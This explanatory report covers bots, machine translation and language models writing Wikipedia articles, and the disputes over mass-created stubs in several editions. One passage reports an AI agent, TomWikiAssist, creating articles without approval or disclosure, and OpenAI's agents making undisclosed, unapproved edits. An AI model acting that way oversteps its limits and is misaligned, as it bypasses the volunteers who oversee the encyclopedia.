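# What happens to a knowledge commons when machines write much of it

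## What are a knowledge commons and an automated contributor?

A knowledge commons is a shared body of knowledge that its contributors write, check and govern by their own rules. The largest is Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia that volunteers have been building since 2001. It has more than 300 separately run editions, one per language. Together they hold over 67 million articles, according to Greig (2026), *Wikimedia Foundation*, a report for the news site The Record. Since 2002, programs have created some of these articles by inserting figures from databases into ready-made sentences. Translation software came later, followed from late 2022 by large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write prose on request. In several editions, programs started most of the existing articles.

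### Why a text is not a pasture

Scholars borrowed the word "commons" from its use for grazing land, forests and fisheries. *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (Hess and Ostrom, 2007) defines a commons as a resource that a group of people share and that is subject to social dilemmas, roughly situations where each person acts sensibly alone but the group ends up worse off. A commons can thrive or fail, so the term doesn't imply approval.

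The best-known dilemma comes from "The Tragedy of the Commons", a 1968 essay by the biologist Garrett Hardin. Each herdsman on a shared pasture gains the full value of one more cow and bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, so all of them keep adding cows until the grass is gone. Hess and Ostrom object that Hardin was describing land open to everyone, with no rules and hardly any communication among the herdsmen. An article in Scientific American similarly argues that Hardin confused the pasture with the way people govern it. Field studies found many groups that had kept a shared resource going for a long time. Ostrom, a political scientist, used these studies to list features that such groups tend to have, including clear boundaries, rules that members can change, monitoring by the members themselves, penalties that start small, and easy ways to settle disputes. Most of these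 features fit Wikipedia tolerably well, but it lacks a clear boundary because almost anyone may join. Hess and Ostrom warn that the list came from small, homogeneous systems and may not apply to something as large as a knowledge commons.

A more basic difference is that knowledge isn't used up when people use it. Economists sort goods by how hard it is to keep people out and by how far one person's use leaves less for the next, a property Hess and Ostrom call subtractability. An irrigation system is hard to fence off, and every litre one farmer draws is lost to the others. Useful knowledge is also hard to fence off, but an article remains intact after a million people have read it. Levine, a contributor to the same volume, quotes Thomas Jefferson's remark that whoever receives an idea from him "receives instruction himself without lessening mine". Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*,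 considers the comparison with older commons worth making but the two fundamentally different.

Levine notes that Hess and Ostrom find three things in a knowledge commons: ideas, the artifacts that carry them (articles, maps, databases) and facilities such as libraries and computers. Everything except the ideas can be overused, including the computers. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, reported that AI agents it attributes to OpenAI had sent its sites millions of automated requests. According to Greig, that traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May.

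Artifacts need upkeep, and for an encyclopedia this is the tighter limit. Somebody has to notice wrong dates, look up sources and merge duplicate articles. This work is called curation, and a volunteer who spends an hour on one page can't spend it on another. Volunteers' attention is therefore the resource that can run out, like the grass in a shared pasture. Hess and Ostrom name "pollution and degradation" among the typical threats to a knowledge commons, which describes a flood of unchecked text better than overgrazing does. Bad articles don't remove good ones, but readers often can't tell which articles anyone has checked.

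*Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025), a review of research on generating Wikipedia content automatically, cites earlier findings that more than half of Wikipedia's articles never improve in quality after their creation. It also reports that the community has raised barriers to new contributions because volunteers have too little time for all the checking. As a hypothetical example, if 50 volunteers each spent two hours a week checking articles, at ten minutes an article, they would check 600 a week. A program that saves twenty pages a minute, the normal limit for bots on the English edition, would produce 600 in half an hour.

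### Production without a manager

The legal scholar Yochai Benkler gave Wikipedia's way of working its usual name, "commons-based peer production". He explains the term in *Peer Production and Sharing*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Networks* (2006). "Commons-based" means that no one has exclusive control over the material, as someone always does with property. "Peer production" means that people choose their own tasks, without direction from managers or prices. An institute that gave away everything it produced but assigned its staff their work would create a commons without peer production. In the later *Peer Production and Cooperation*, Benkler adds that authority in such projects tends to rest much more on participation, merit and personal standing than on ownership or contract. One form of this is "do-ocracy", where those who do the work decide.

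Zhu and Walker (2026) use the same framework in *The AI Democratization Paradox*, a study of translation on Wikipedia. In their account, the Wikimedia Foundation supplies the infrastructure and a governance framework, and volunteers supply the content and enforce rules they make themselves.

Volunteers could start work without asking, and no written rule was needed to limit how much each one added, because one person can type only so much. A program can add far more, which is probably why bots are the main case in which Wikipedia's editors insist on permission first.

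### How a language edition works

Each language edition of Wikipedia has its own editors and rules. In most editions, a visitor can change a page immediately, with or without an account. Administrators (volunteers whom other editors trust with extra tools) can restrict pages that attract abuse. Some editions make it harder to create a page. On the English edition, for example, newcomers often need an experienced editor's approval before a new article appears.

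Reeves and Simperl use the article on Hanger Lane, a London Underground station, to show the usual parts of an article. It has prose in sections, a list of references, a box of links to related pages, categories, and an "infobox", which is a table of facts such as the station's location, opening dates and passenger numbers. It also has a talk page, where editors argue about the article, and a history of every saved version. Many articles have hardly any of this. A stub is a very short article, often one to three sentences and a table, which its creator leaves for others to expand, though they may never do so.

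Editors use two rules, verifiability and notability, to decide much of what to keep. Verifiability requires that a reader can find each claim in the source cited for it, so an error copied faithfully from a respectable source passes. Notability requires that independent sources have covered the subject in enough depth to support an article. Editors who think a page fails can propose deleting it. Administrators delete the most obvious cases, such as vandalism, on sight. Editors usually debate the rest for about a week, which also takes up their attention.

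Bots face a stricter procedure. The May 2024 version of English Wikipedia's bot policy gives three reasons: bots can edit far faster than people, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and a faulty bot can do severe damage. An operator must therefore state precisely what the bot will do and show that other editors want it done. A panel of experienced volunteers, the Bot Approvals Group, then usually allows a short supervised trial before it approves the task. The bot runs from its own labelled account, and its operator must repair any damage it does. Large-scale page creation needs this approval even if a person triggers the creation of each page. The community never defined "large-scale", but nobody opposed a suggestion that it mean anything above 25 or 50 pages. Once a bot is approved, the software by default hides its edits from the list of recent changes, where many volunteers look for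 bad edits.

The editions are separate but share a database, Wikidata. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) describes it as the free database of facts behind Wikipedia, which researchers, librarians and developers can also query from outside. Wikidata has one entry for Hanger Lane station, which lists the article about it in each edition that has one. Many infoboxes take their values from such entries, so a correction or a mistake in one entry can reach readers in dozens of languages.

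### Four kinds of automated contributor

In this report, an automated contributor is a program that supplies the text of articles. Examples include template bots, machine translation, language models that a person operates, and self-directed agents. They differ in where the words come from and how much a person decides before the text is published.

A template bot fills the gaps in a few set sentences with data from a table, without using a language model. Given a register of villages, it takes the first row and saves a page stating that Arden is a village in the district of Wells with 214 inhabitants (an invented case), then takes the next row. According to Reeves and Simperl, Wikipedia's first bot did this with United States census results, and Lsjbot, which created most of the Cebuano edition, is also a template bot. Because the pages are so uniform, checking them takes less time than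 the half-hour calculation above suggests. An editor who has approved the database and the sentences has checked a good part of every page, and if a column turns out to be wrong, the operator can correct all the pages in one run. Wikipedia's guidance on bot-created articles follows the same reasoning. Its example is a bot that writes about comets from a database of observations, which would be acceptable if editors trusted the database, the comets were notable, and wide discussion and a trial came first. The pages must also not leave the community with tedious upkeep.

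With machine translation, the words come from an article in another language. Zhu and Walker call the effect "expertise unbundling". Creating an article once took a person who both knew the subject and wrote the language well. Now someone who knows the subject can produce a draft in a language they barely speak and leave the polishing to a native speaker. This requires a native speaker with time to spare, and Zhu and Walker point out that the drafts may overwhelm a community with few editors. The footnotes are also carried over, and they often cite sources that readers of the new article cannot read.

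A person may ask a language model to tidy a paragraph or write a whole article, then paste in the result. The page history records this as an ordinary human edit. There is no database row or foreign-language original to compare the text with, so a checker has to verify each claim separately. English Wikipedia limited these uses in March 2026. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* quotes the new guideline, which lets editors accept a model's refinements to their own writing after review, so long as the model "doesn't introduce content of its own".

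An agent is a language model that is connected to tools, such as a web browser, and chooses its next action by itself. In early March 2026, an account named TomWikiAssist began editing the English Wikipedia and created several articles. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a blog post in which the agent lists three of them, "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight". According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who review new pages recognised the style as machine-written. The account then disclosed that an AI agent was running it, and an editor blocked it. Gizmodo, citing the agent's blog, adds that somebody had told the agent to edit Wikipedia, but that it picked the articles and made the changes without human approval.

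The bot policy defines a bot as any program that needs no further human decisions after launch, so TomWikiAssist was an unapproved bot. But the approval procedure fits agents poorly. It requires operators to state precisely what their program will do, and the operator of an agent that picks its own subjects cannot know that. TomWikiAssist was not the only such case in 2026. Greig reports that the Wikimedia Foundation's October investigation also found unpublished edits to Wikipedia pages by OpenAI's agents, made without the disclosure and approval that the rules require.

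The categories overlap at the edges. A language model can translate, and an agent could run a template script.

Maintenance bots belong to none of them. They repair links, add warning tags and undo vandalism on existing pages, but they do not write articles. Some are quite sophisticated, such as ClueBot NG, which uses a neural network and has reverted vandalism on the English edition since 2010. Maintenance bots are also far more common than bots that write articles. Reeves and Simperl cite a study that sorted 1,601 Wikipedia bots into nine types. Only one type, the "generator", creates pages, and generators were rare and made comparatively few edits.

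### Four ways to count their share

Reeves and Simperl report that bots make up to 16.5% of the edits on the English edition, and that programs generated more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of edits and the second is a share of articles.

An invented edition of 100,000 articles shows how much such measures can differ. A template bot created 80,000 of the articles as 50-word stubs, each in a single edit. No one has edited them since, and each gets one view a month. People wrote the other 20,000, which average 600 words and 36 edits each, and get an average of 200 views a month.

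| What is counted | Template bot | People | Bot's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles created | 80,000 | 20,000 | 80% |
| Words | 4 million | 12 million | 25% |
| Edits | 80,000 | 720,000 | 10% |
| Page views in a month | 80,000 | 4 million | 2% |

All four shares are correct. For someone worried about what readers see, page views matter most, and the bot's articles receive very few of them. For someone training a language model on the edition's text, the share of words matters most, and a quarter of the words come from the same few sentence patterns. For the volunteers, the number of articles matters most, because every page can attract vandalism or go out of date, whether or not anybody reads it. The share of edits mainly measures activity, and it misleads most easily. If a maintenance bot fixed 200,000 links, programs would account for 28% of all edits, although the fixes added no new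 text.

Article counts usually credit whoever saved the first version, so a bot's stub still counts as the bot's after people have expanded it into a long article, and a page that somebody began by hand and later rewrote with a chatbot still counts as human. The share credited to machines can also be many times larger or smaller among articles created last month than among all existing articles.

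Each of these counts also needs a record of which edits a program made. That record exists for template bots because approved bots run from labelled accounts. Text that a person pastes from a language model has no such label, so any figure for it is an estimate, usually based on the prose itself.

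## How did bots come to write most of several Wikipedias?

Rambot, the first program to write Wikipedia articles in bulk, had no labelled account. Its creator, Derek Ramsey, an out-of-work computer science graduate, joined the English edition in September 2002 and noticed how few American towns had an article. *Textual Curation* (Kennedy, 2016), a book on how people and programs write encyclopedias, describes how he added the missing ones using the Census Bureau's website, which already had most of the facts that a short article about a town needs. Ramsey created about 3,000 articles on counties by hand. For the remaining 33,932 towns and cities, he wrote Rambot, a script that inserted census figures into a fixed text. It worked through the list between 19 and 25 October 2002.

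That comes to about 4,800 articles a day. The English edition had roughly 50,000 articles at the time and grew by about 60% in a week. Major printed encyclopedias had left small towns out because gathering the facts and writing thousands of similar entries would have taken editors' time away from subjects more people would look up. Once Ramsey had a working script, each new town took him no more effort than the last. Rambot probably wasn't Wikipedia's first bot, although Reeves and Simperl say it was, because other bots were already doing small jobs on the site. But nobody had created articles on this scale before.

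On his Wikipedia profile page, *User:Ram-Man*, Ramsey attributes the project partly to a mathematical background that drew him to programming and statistics. Many casual editors also seemed reluctant to start a page, so he expected that a basic stub would encourage them to contribute.

*Textual Curation* gives mixed evidence for this. One editor, Meelar, said of the town articles that without Rambot's starting point "I wouldn't have bothered to write any of my contributions". People began improving the article on Syracuse, New York, at once. But the stub on Darwin, Minnesota, a town of about 350 people, attracted almost nobody. Rambot's first version had 358 words, and more than ten years later the article had 678. Bots had made 34 of its 58 edits, and about half of the human edits were either vandalism or repairs to it. Darwin is known for an enormous ball of twine, which the article didn't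 mention until 2012. Darwin is the better test, because Syracuse is much larger and people might well have written about it without a bot.

Other editors had mixed feelings about the experiment. reframe[Tech]'s *My Colleague the Robot* (2017) describes how Rambot's pages swamped the list of recent changes, so people could no longer follow each other's work. More than 2,000 of the pages were defective. Some editors wanted to stop using bots, at least for a time, but the community kept the articles and tightened the rules. Bots now need separate accounts because Ramsey had run the script under his own name, and nobody could tell his edits from the program's.

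Ramsey's method could also work in other languages. Wikipedia's *rambot Article Translation Project* aimed to translate the town and county articles for other editions. Translating 34,000 articles one by one would take years, but translating their shared text once covers everything except place names and a few grammatical details.

Small editions soon grew in this way. The Cebuano edition, in a language of the southern Philippines, grew from 1,400 articles on 1 November 2006 to 26,511 on 7 February 2007, largely because a bot was adding articles on French municipalities. In 2007, bots also added over 100,000 articles each to the editions in Lombard, a language of northern Italy, and Volapük, a language invented in the nineteenth century, according to The ed17's *Bot-created Wikipedia articles covered in the Wall Street Journal*, a July 2014 report for Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper. Lombard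 editors later deleted most of their bot-created articles.

### How Lsjbot makes an article

Sverker Johansson, a Swede who has worked in physics and linguistics, edited Wikipedia by hand for four years before he turned to bots in 2011. He had seen pages of a sentence or two made by other people's bots, and remembers thinking, "I can do that. I can do better" (Phiddian, 2025, *Wikipedia's largest non-English version was created by a bot*). His program, Lsjbot, had created about 9.5 million articles in several languages by January 2019.

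Wilson (2020), in *The World’s Second Largest Wikipedia Is Written Almost Entirely by One Bot*, gives Johansson's account of his method. Johansson starts by choosing a domain, such as animals or places, and looks for a machine-readable database that covers it. For places he used GeoNames, a free worldwide list of geographical names. Then he writes sentences with gaps. The bot fills the gaps from the database, adds an infobox, categories and links to other articles, and saves the page.

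Someone has to work out what each column means and choose words for its codes after finding the database and before writing the sentences. The mountain below is invented, but its columns are like those in GeoNames.

| Column | Value | What the bot does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Mount Harrow | Uses it as the title and in the first sentence |
| Feature code | MT | Looks up the word "mountain" |
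| Country code | AU | Looks up "Australia" and links to that article |
| Region | New South Wales | Fills the second sentence and picks the category |
| Coordinates | 31.20° S, 150.85° E | Puts them in the infobox |
| Elevation | 1,142 | Fills the third sentence |
| Population | blank | Leaves out the fourth sentence |

Suppose the templates are "X is a Y in Z", "It lies in the state of R", "It rises E metres above sea level" and "It has P inhabitants". The stub reads, in English: "Mount Harrow is a mountain in Australia. It lies in the state of New South Wales. It rises 1,142 metres above sea level." An infobox beside the text gives the coordinates, and the foot of the page has a reference to GeoNames and a category for mountains in New South Wales. The bot saves the page and reads the next record.

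Lsjbot's articles vary more than one might expect because the bot chooses sentences based on the information available. Johansson told Phiddian that it has a few hundred sentence templates. One for animals is "The X is a Y that belongs to the Z family", which the bot might complete with lion, mammal and cat. If an article can have ten optional sentences, there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible combinations, though readers still see the same ten sentences repeatedly.

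Almost all the human labour goes into the templates and word lists, however many articles the bot produces. If "a few hundred" templates means 300, and a typical article uses three, as Mount Harrow's does, the average template appears in about 53,000 articles in the Cebuano edition alone. To work in another language, the templates and lists must be translated with some care. "Mountain" in Cebuano is *bukid*, which means a field in Tagalog, the most widely spoken language of the Philippines. Johansson isn't fluent in Cebuano, but his wife is a native speaker and helped him write the sentences.

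Grammar also causes problems. The makers of Mbabel, a tool that drafts articles from Wikidata, found that a sentence about a film director has to change with the director's sex in Portuguese but not in English. Érica Azzellini, one of the makers, told Wilson that she reworded such sentences so they would fit either sex.

Lsjbot fills in templates from database records, so the same record and templates produce the same page every time, and the bot can't add a fact that neither contains. A large language model learns from a huge quantity of text which words tend to follow which, and composes new sentences from what it has learned. Lsjbot learned nothing from text, so it isn't a language model, and Johansson was speaking loosely when he told Phiddian that his templates were the bot's "core language model". A wrong figure in the database becomes a wrong figure in the article, though the mistake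 can at least be traced to its origin. Josh Lim, who edits Philippine-language editions, was therefore too generous when he told Phiddian that one can argue about the translations but the underlying facts are true.

The same method can be used without saving millions of pages. Mbabel leaves its draft on a user's test page, and a person decides whether to publish it. Another tool, ArticlePlaceholder, stores no article at all. reframe[Tech]'s *Where algorithms replace, complement and inspire Wikipedia’s authors* (2017) gives the example of a reader in Tirana looking for a subject that the Albanian edition lacks. The tool shows the facts from Wikidata as a table, which nobody could mistake for an article written by a person. Readers get much the same information as from a stub, and volunteers have no extra page to look after. However, the tool doesn't raise the edition's article count, which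 people use to rank Wikipedias.

### The Swedish, Cebuano and Waray editions

Lsjbot worked mainly in Swedish, Cebuano and Waray, a language spoken by about 3.6 million people in the eastern Philippines. The Swedish edition reached one million articles on 15 June 2013. Lsjbot wrote the millionth article and had created 454,000 of the total by then. A year later the edition had 1.7 million articles and was the fourth-largest Wikipedia. The ed17 reported that the bot could create 10,000 articles on a good day.

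The Waray Wikipedia had relied on bots before Johansson arrived. It had fewer than ten contributors a month until April 2009, yet passed 100,000 articles in August 2010. With Lsjbot's help, it reached a million on 8 June 2014, before any other Wikipedia in a Philippine language.

Lsjbot started work on the Cebuano edition in December 2012, when the edition had about 30,000 articles. It had 100,000 by 2 February 2013 and 150,000 a week later. It passed one million on 16 July 2014, two million in February 2016 and five million on 8 August 2017, gaining about 5,500 articles a day over those last eighteen months. By then Johansson had moved on to a different kind of database. In July 2015 nearly 96% of the Cebuano articles were about living things, mostly species. Phiddian counts about two million articles on plants and animals today and four million on geography, so most of the later growth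 came from articles about places.

The fullest breakdown of the Cebuano edition dates from early 2020. Guilherme Morandini, a volunteer who fights vandalism across many editions, found that Lsjbot had created 5,331,028 of its 5,378,570 articles, or 99.12%. Wilson, who reports the figures, adds that the bot had made over 24 million of the edition's 29.5 million edits, about 81%. Thirty of the 35 most active accounts were bots, including all of the top ten. Other accounts created the remaining 47,542 articles. The articles on French municipalities from 2006 and 2007 probably make up about half of those, which would leave somewhat more than 20,000 created by people, or fewer than one article in 200.

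The edit count also shows that Lsjbot did more than create pages, since it had made about four and a half edits for every article it created. Wilson found it doing only maintenance at the time. It must have gone back to creating articles soon afterwards, because the edition passed six million articles in October 2021. The edition has hardly grown since then.

| Edition | One million articles | Articles in late 2026 | Active users |
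|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | June 2013 | 2,631,616 | 4,643 |
| Cebuano | July 2014 | 6,116,266 | 245 |
| Waray | June 2014 | 1,267,057 | 80 |

"Active users" here are registered accounts that did anything on the site in the previous 30 days, so a single edit is enough to qualify. Wilson's article gives the Cebuano edition 14 active users in one place and 148 in another. The Swedish edition is the only one of the three that has shrunk. It had about 3.7 million articles in early 2020, and its editors have since deleted many stubs.

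Wikipedia's volunteers have a rough measure of how much people work on an edition relative to its size, which they call depth:

depth = (edits ÷ articles) × (other pages ÷ articles) × (1 − articles ÷ all pages)

"Other pages" include talk pages, user pages and help pages. An edition scores well if its articles are revised many times and discussed a lot. For Waray in October 2026, the three terms are 6.11, 1.27 and 0.559, which gives a depth of 4.3. Tagalog scores 143. Among the big editions that had relied on bots by July 2014, The ed17 gives Vietnamese 18 and Swedish 11, against 90 for German. Maintenance bots inflate the first term, but they can't easily explain differences this large. Depth also doesn't measure whether an article is correct.

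### The Vietnamese, Serbo-Croatian and Egyptian Arabic editions

Johansson wasn't the only person using scripts to write articles. The ed17 noted that five of the first twelve editions to reach a million articles had significant help from scripts. These were Lsjbot's three and the Dutch and Vietnamese editions.

The Vietnamese edition allows bots to create articles, but for its first several years they hardly did so. By August 2008 bots had created about 432 of its 50,000 articles, and by September 2009 about 5% of 100,000. The total number of articles then rose to half a million by September 2012 and a million by June 2014, and by 2023 bots had created more than 58% of them. The edition now has 1,306,718 articles and 4,031 active users. At a bot share of 58%, people started roughly half a million articles, about ten times as many as the Tagalog edition has in total. An edition can therefore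 have mostly bot-created articles and still have a large, active community, as the Swedish edition did.

The Serbo-Croatian edition is closer to the Philippine pattern. Programs generated more than half of its 462,074 articles, though Reeves and Simperl name neither the programs nor the people who ran them. It has only 281 active users, because most volunteers write for the separate Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian editions, which cover the standard forms of the same language. The Serbian edition alone has 1,781 active users, though bots had created 49% of its articles by 2023. With the available writers divided among four editions, a bot doesn't have to be especially productive to create more articles than the volunteers in one of the smaller communities.

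Most of the Egyptian Arabic edition's growth came in a single year. It had a little over 20,000 articles in August 2019 and passed one million on 28 July 2020, a gain of more than 2,600 a day. It now has 1,634,275. Reeves and Simperl attribute over a million of these to a single user, who generated them automatically, and note that editors dispute their quality. Many of the biographies and place articles follow a template, with little prose and few or no citations. If this user worked from an ordinary account, as Ramsey did in 2002, any count based on labelled bots would treat a million machine-made articles as written by a person.

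Bots wrote part of the larger editions too. reframe[Tech] estimated in 2017 that they had written about 10% of the entries in English and German. Their share is smaller there partly because people wrote so much more. Rambot's 33,932 town articles amount to less than half a percent of today's English edition, but they would equal two thirds of the Tagalog one. English editors also became stricter about bots after Rambot, and they cleaned up after later ones. According to Wikipedia's page on bot-created articles, one bot made about 20,000 pages on asteroids from NASA data, and editors eventually replaced most of them with redirects because the asteroids weren't notable. In an edition with only a handful of regular editors, a programmer who wants to run a bot may meet little resistance.

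Some communities also wanted high article counts. Lim told Phiddian that bots had set off a "race to the bottom" among the Philippine editions, in which editors valued quantity over quality. Tagalog editors joined in, and their edition reached about 80,000 articles. Lim and others have been removing short articles ever since, and the edition had 50,783 articles in November 2026.

### Why Johansson did it, and who reads the result

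Johansson chose Cebuano because it is his wife's language. "I'm not really fluent in her language, but I wanted to help anyway," he told Phiddian. He also hoped that a large stock of articles would attract enough readers and editors to build something richer, which is Ramsey's theory applied to a whole edition instead of a town.

He also argued that volunteers' coverage of subjects is skewed, because they are mainly young white men who write about what interests them. Articles generated from a database don't depend on volunteers' interests in that way, and there is some support for his point. Heather Ford, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, was part of a team that compared how the English and Cebuano editions portray Australian places. The English edition concentrated more on cities and less on natural features than the Cebuano one, which Lsjbot had filled from a database.

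But databases are uneven too, and readers may not want an even spread of subjects. Lim was embarrassed that the early Cebuano edition had thousands of articles on French municipalities and very few on local subjects. Critics doubted that the stubs were worth having. Achim Raschka, an editor of the German edition, referred The ed17 to Denis Diderot's entry on the aguaxima in the eighteenth-century French *Encyclopédie*. Diderot knew only that the aguaxima was a plant in Brazil, and he complained that he was including it for readers who would rather find nothing in an article, or something stupid, than find no article.

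Cebuano has at least 16 million speakers, but few of them seem to read the Cebuano edition. Phiddian, using Wikimedia's statistics, reports that it gets tens of thousands of page views a month from the Philippines. The English edition gets more than 100 million there, and the Tagalog edition about 2 million. Even if the Cebuano figure were as high as 100,000, that would be one view a month for every 61 articles. The Tagalog edition has less than a hundredth as many articles and gets around 40 views per article a month from the Philippines.

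These numbers are an imperfect measure because they record readers' locations rather than their languages, and many Cebuano speakers live abroad. But the foreign traffic doesn't seem to come from emigrants. In figures available in March 2021, about 30% of the Cebuano edition's views came from China, 22% from the United States and 11% from the Philippines, roughly the same share as from France. The Waray edition had a similar pattern, with less than 8% of views from the Philippines. Some of these visits may well have come from programs.

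Lim blames the low readership on history more than on the bot. In his view colonial rule taught Filipinos to value their own languages less, and the Tagalog edition, which people largely wrote, also comes a very distant second to English. He is probably right, since someone who learned chemistry or geography in English will tend to search in English, whatever the Cebuano edition contains. But this doesn't explain the gap between Cebuano and Tagalog, though Tagalog has the advantage of being the basis of the national language. The Egyptian Arabic edition is a partial comparison. In December 2022, with well over a million articles, it had 2 million page views from Egypt, against 43 million for the edition in standard Arabic and 18 million for English. Neither case shows how many readers these editions would have had without the bots, but in neither did a million extra articles bring readership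 close to that of the more widely read editions.

Lsjbot has been largely inactive since 2021. Johansson told Wilson that "opinions shifted" on the Swedish Wikipedia, and Waray editors could not agree on whether a bot should create articles. In 2025, he gave Phiddian two reasons for retiring the program altogether: people were still arguing over its use, and the critical mass of Cebuano readers and editors had never arrived.

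## What did the disputes over mass-generated stubs decide?

The argument that helped retire Lsjbot began in 2007, before the bot existed. Editors have never agreed on a Wikipedia-wide rule about mass-generated stubs. Each language edition has mostly decided for itself, so the outcome has depended a lot on how many people it had to debate the stubs and clean them up.

### The Volapük edition

Volapük has about 200 speakers, by an optimistic estimate. In 2007 an editor named Sérgio Meira used a program called SmeiraBot to add stubs on towns in France, Italy and the United States to the Volapük Wikipedia. The edition grew from about 5,000 articles in June to more than 110,000 by November, overtaking the Arabic, Turkish and Korean editions. Chuck Smith, who founded the Esperanto edition, asked why Meira favoured "quantity at the great expense of quality". Meira answered that he hoped to interest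 people in the language by "doing something a little crazy". He got the idea from the English edition's articles on American towns, which Rambot had created.

On 21 September 2007 someone proposed closing the edition altogether. Editors from across Wikipedia argued about it until 6 November, and the edition stayed open. A second proposal, made on Christmas Day, would have removed every bot-created article and sent the rest to the Wikimedia Incubator, a site where would-be editions start out. That failed too, in January 2008. The same month somebody drafted a general policy against overusing bots, which still had not been agreed in July 2014.

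The edition also has a good collection of articles on the history of the Volapük movement, most of which other editions lack or cover more briefly. Closing it would have punished the people who wrote them for what a bot did. The second proposal would have kept those articles but demoted the edition. In the end, outsiders did not have to intervene, because most of the bot's articles were gone by 2022. The edition now has 58,898 articles.

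Lombard editors acted sooner. After their own surge in bot-created articles, they declared a moratorium on new ones and deleted most of the existing ones, which left about 31,000 by 2014, according to The ed17.

### The Cebuano edition

A decade later, in 2017 and 2018, deletion was again proposed, this time for the whole of the much larger Cebuano edition, including the small fraction of articles that people had written. Phiddian reports that volunteers had found grammatical mistakes in many pages, and sometimes factual ones, caused by poor translation. There were far too few editors to correct them. The organised Philippine Wikimedia community strongly opposed the plan. Wikimedia's Language Committee, which rules on opening and closing editions, refused it on the ground that each community decides on its own content.

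The Wikimedia Foundation takes the same position on bots. Adora Svitak, who worked there, told Wilson that rules about their use were strictly up to each community. This principle makes sense for the German or Swedish editions, where thousands of people can debate a question. It is harder to apply to an edition where one outsider's program had started 99% of the articles, because the people left to decide had written almost none of the content.

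The committee did accept a proposal to close the Greenlandic edition, whose language has roughly 60,000 speakers. In *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, a member explains that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and that machine-generated text was often nonsense that could misrepresent the language. The Cebuano edition had some bad text too, so the clearer difference is that it had a small community and people who spoke up for it.

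### The Swedish reversal

Swedish editors supported Lsjbot at first and prepared carefully for its work. In September 2015, as the edition passed two million articles, a supporter who signed as Anders described the preparations on Wikimedia's mailing list. The GeoNames database had around nine million entries, and the Swedes had spent several months looking into their quality, their links to Wikidata and the notability of the places. They left out regions where the data were poor. After discussion, they also excluded wells in the Bahrain desert, mostly because they knew too little about them. The bot could now also look up a nearby lake or mountain and the nearest large town. For Macedonia alone it produced over 10,000 articles, about ten times as many as the English edition had. It also made 5,000 disambiguation pages, which help readers choose between subjects with the same name.

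Lsjbot stopped creating articles on Swedish Wikipedia in November 2016, when the edition had nearly 3.8 million. By then editors were turning against the bot's articles, objecting to weak sourcing, shallow content, duplicates and outdated information. An October 2021 version of the English Wikipedia article *Lsjbot* puts the early deletions at 20,000 to 40,000 a year. Deletions then sped up sharply, exceeding 5,000 on some days, and the edition fell from 3.72 million articles in July 2020 to 2.99 million a year later. By December 2021 it had fewer than 2.8 million.

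Some of these numbers never had a proper citation, and one source seems to contradict them. Pew Research Center's *English is the most common language on Wikipedia* gives the Swedish edition only 2.5 million articles in January 2020. Wilson, writing that February, put it about 1.64 million behind Cebuano's 5.38 million, or at about 3.7 million, so the higher figure is right for the time. Pew took its data from Wikimedia in December 2025, and its count most likely omits pages that editors had deleted by then.

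If so, about 1.2 million of the articles that existed in early 2020, or roughly a third, have disappeared. But Pew Research Center's figure for January 2015 is 1.9 million, which fits the counts people made at the time (1.7 million in July 2014 and two million in September 2015), so the older stubs, which were largely about species, seem to have survived. Most of the deleted articles must have been the ones about places, which Anders and his colleagues had spent months preparing.

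Those preparations did help editors who changed their minds find the geography articles, because Lsjbot used its own account and put the articles in a category for bot-created pages. There were also enough editors to act, with more than 4,000 active users even today.

Waray editors never agreed on whether to allow the bot, and their disagreement was enough for Johansson to stop running it there too. The stubs stayed, since removing them would have required an agreement and someone to carry it out.

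### Asteroids, villages and Olympians

English Wikipedia had more editors and stricter rules, and its disputes gradually moved from bots to people. A program called ClueBot II created the roughly 20,000 asteroid stubs. According to Wikipedia's page on bot-created articles, the episode led to a notability guideline for astronomical objects. The guideline lets editors redirect a minor asteroid's article to a list without a formal deletion debate if the asteroid's catalogue number is above 2000 and they can't find good sources. This shortcut matters because debating 20,000 articles separately, for a week each, would have taken far more work than creating them by bot.

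Wilson dates the bot policy's restriction on generating content to 2010, but someone copying database rows through an ordinary account is hard to tell from any other busy editor. One administrator created many thousands of stubs on supposed Iranian villages this way from census data. Iran's census counts people by *abadi*, which may be a village, a farm, a factory or a pumping station. The stubs copied the names and populations correctly but were wrong about what the places were. A bot operator who misread a column could have made the same mistake. After the dispute peaked in 2021, editors deleted many of the stubs, and the guideline on places no longer presumes that an abadi deserves an article.

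The sports stubs caused a longer fight. An editor known as Lugnuts had started more than 90,000 articles, many of them biographies of Olympic athletes and cricketers that were only a sentence or two long and cited only a sports database. For years the rules allowed this because competing at the Olympics was enough to make an athlete notable. Early in 2022 editors dropped such participation tests and asked for at least one source that covers the athlete in some depth. That August the Arbitration Committee, an elected panel that handles the worst disputes, banned Lugnuts after a case about conduct in deletion debates.

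The committee also asked for wider discussions, and the one held that autumn dealt with mass creation. It led to a requirement that, with some exceptions, every mass-created article cite at least one independent source likely to cover its subject in depth. In 2023 editors agreed to move about a thousand of Lugnuts's articles on Olympians into draft space, where ordinary readers don't see them but anyone can improve them and move them back.

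I think the new requirement is a better answer than the earlier ones because it changes how much work it takes to create a page.

A database entry doesn't satisfy the sourcing requirement, so most stubs that cite only GeoNames would fail. Somebody has to look for a book or a news article about each subject, which takes minutes instead of seconds and slows creation to a speed that other volunteers can keep up with.

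### Whether the stubs were worth having

Supporters had a stronger case on coverage than critics usually admitted. Riley Huntley, a volunteer who works across editions, randomly sampled 1,000 Lsjbot articles, and Wilson found most of them "surprisingly well constructed". Anders invited readers to compare the bot's article on one Macedonian village with the versions in other languages, many of which contained less. These comparisons showed that the pages were not all worthless, though neither tested whether the facts were right.

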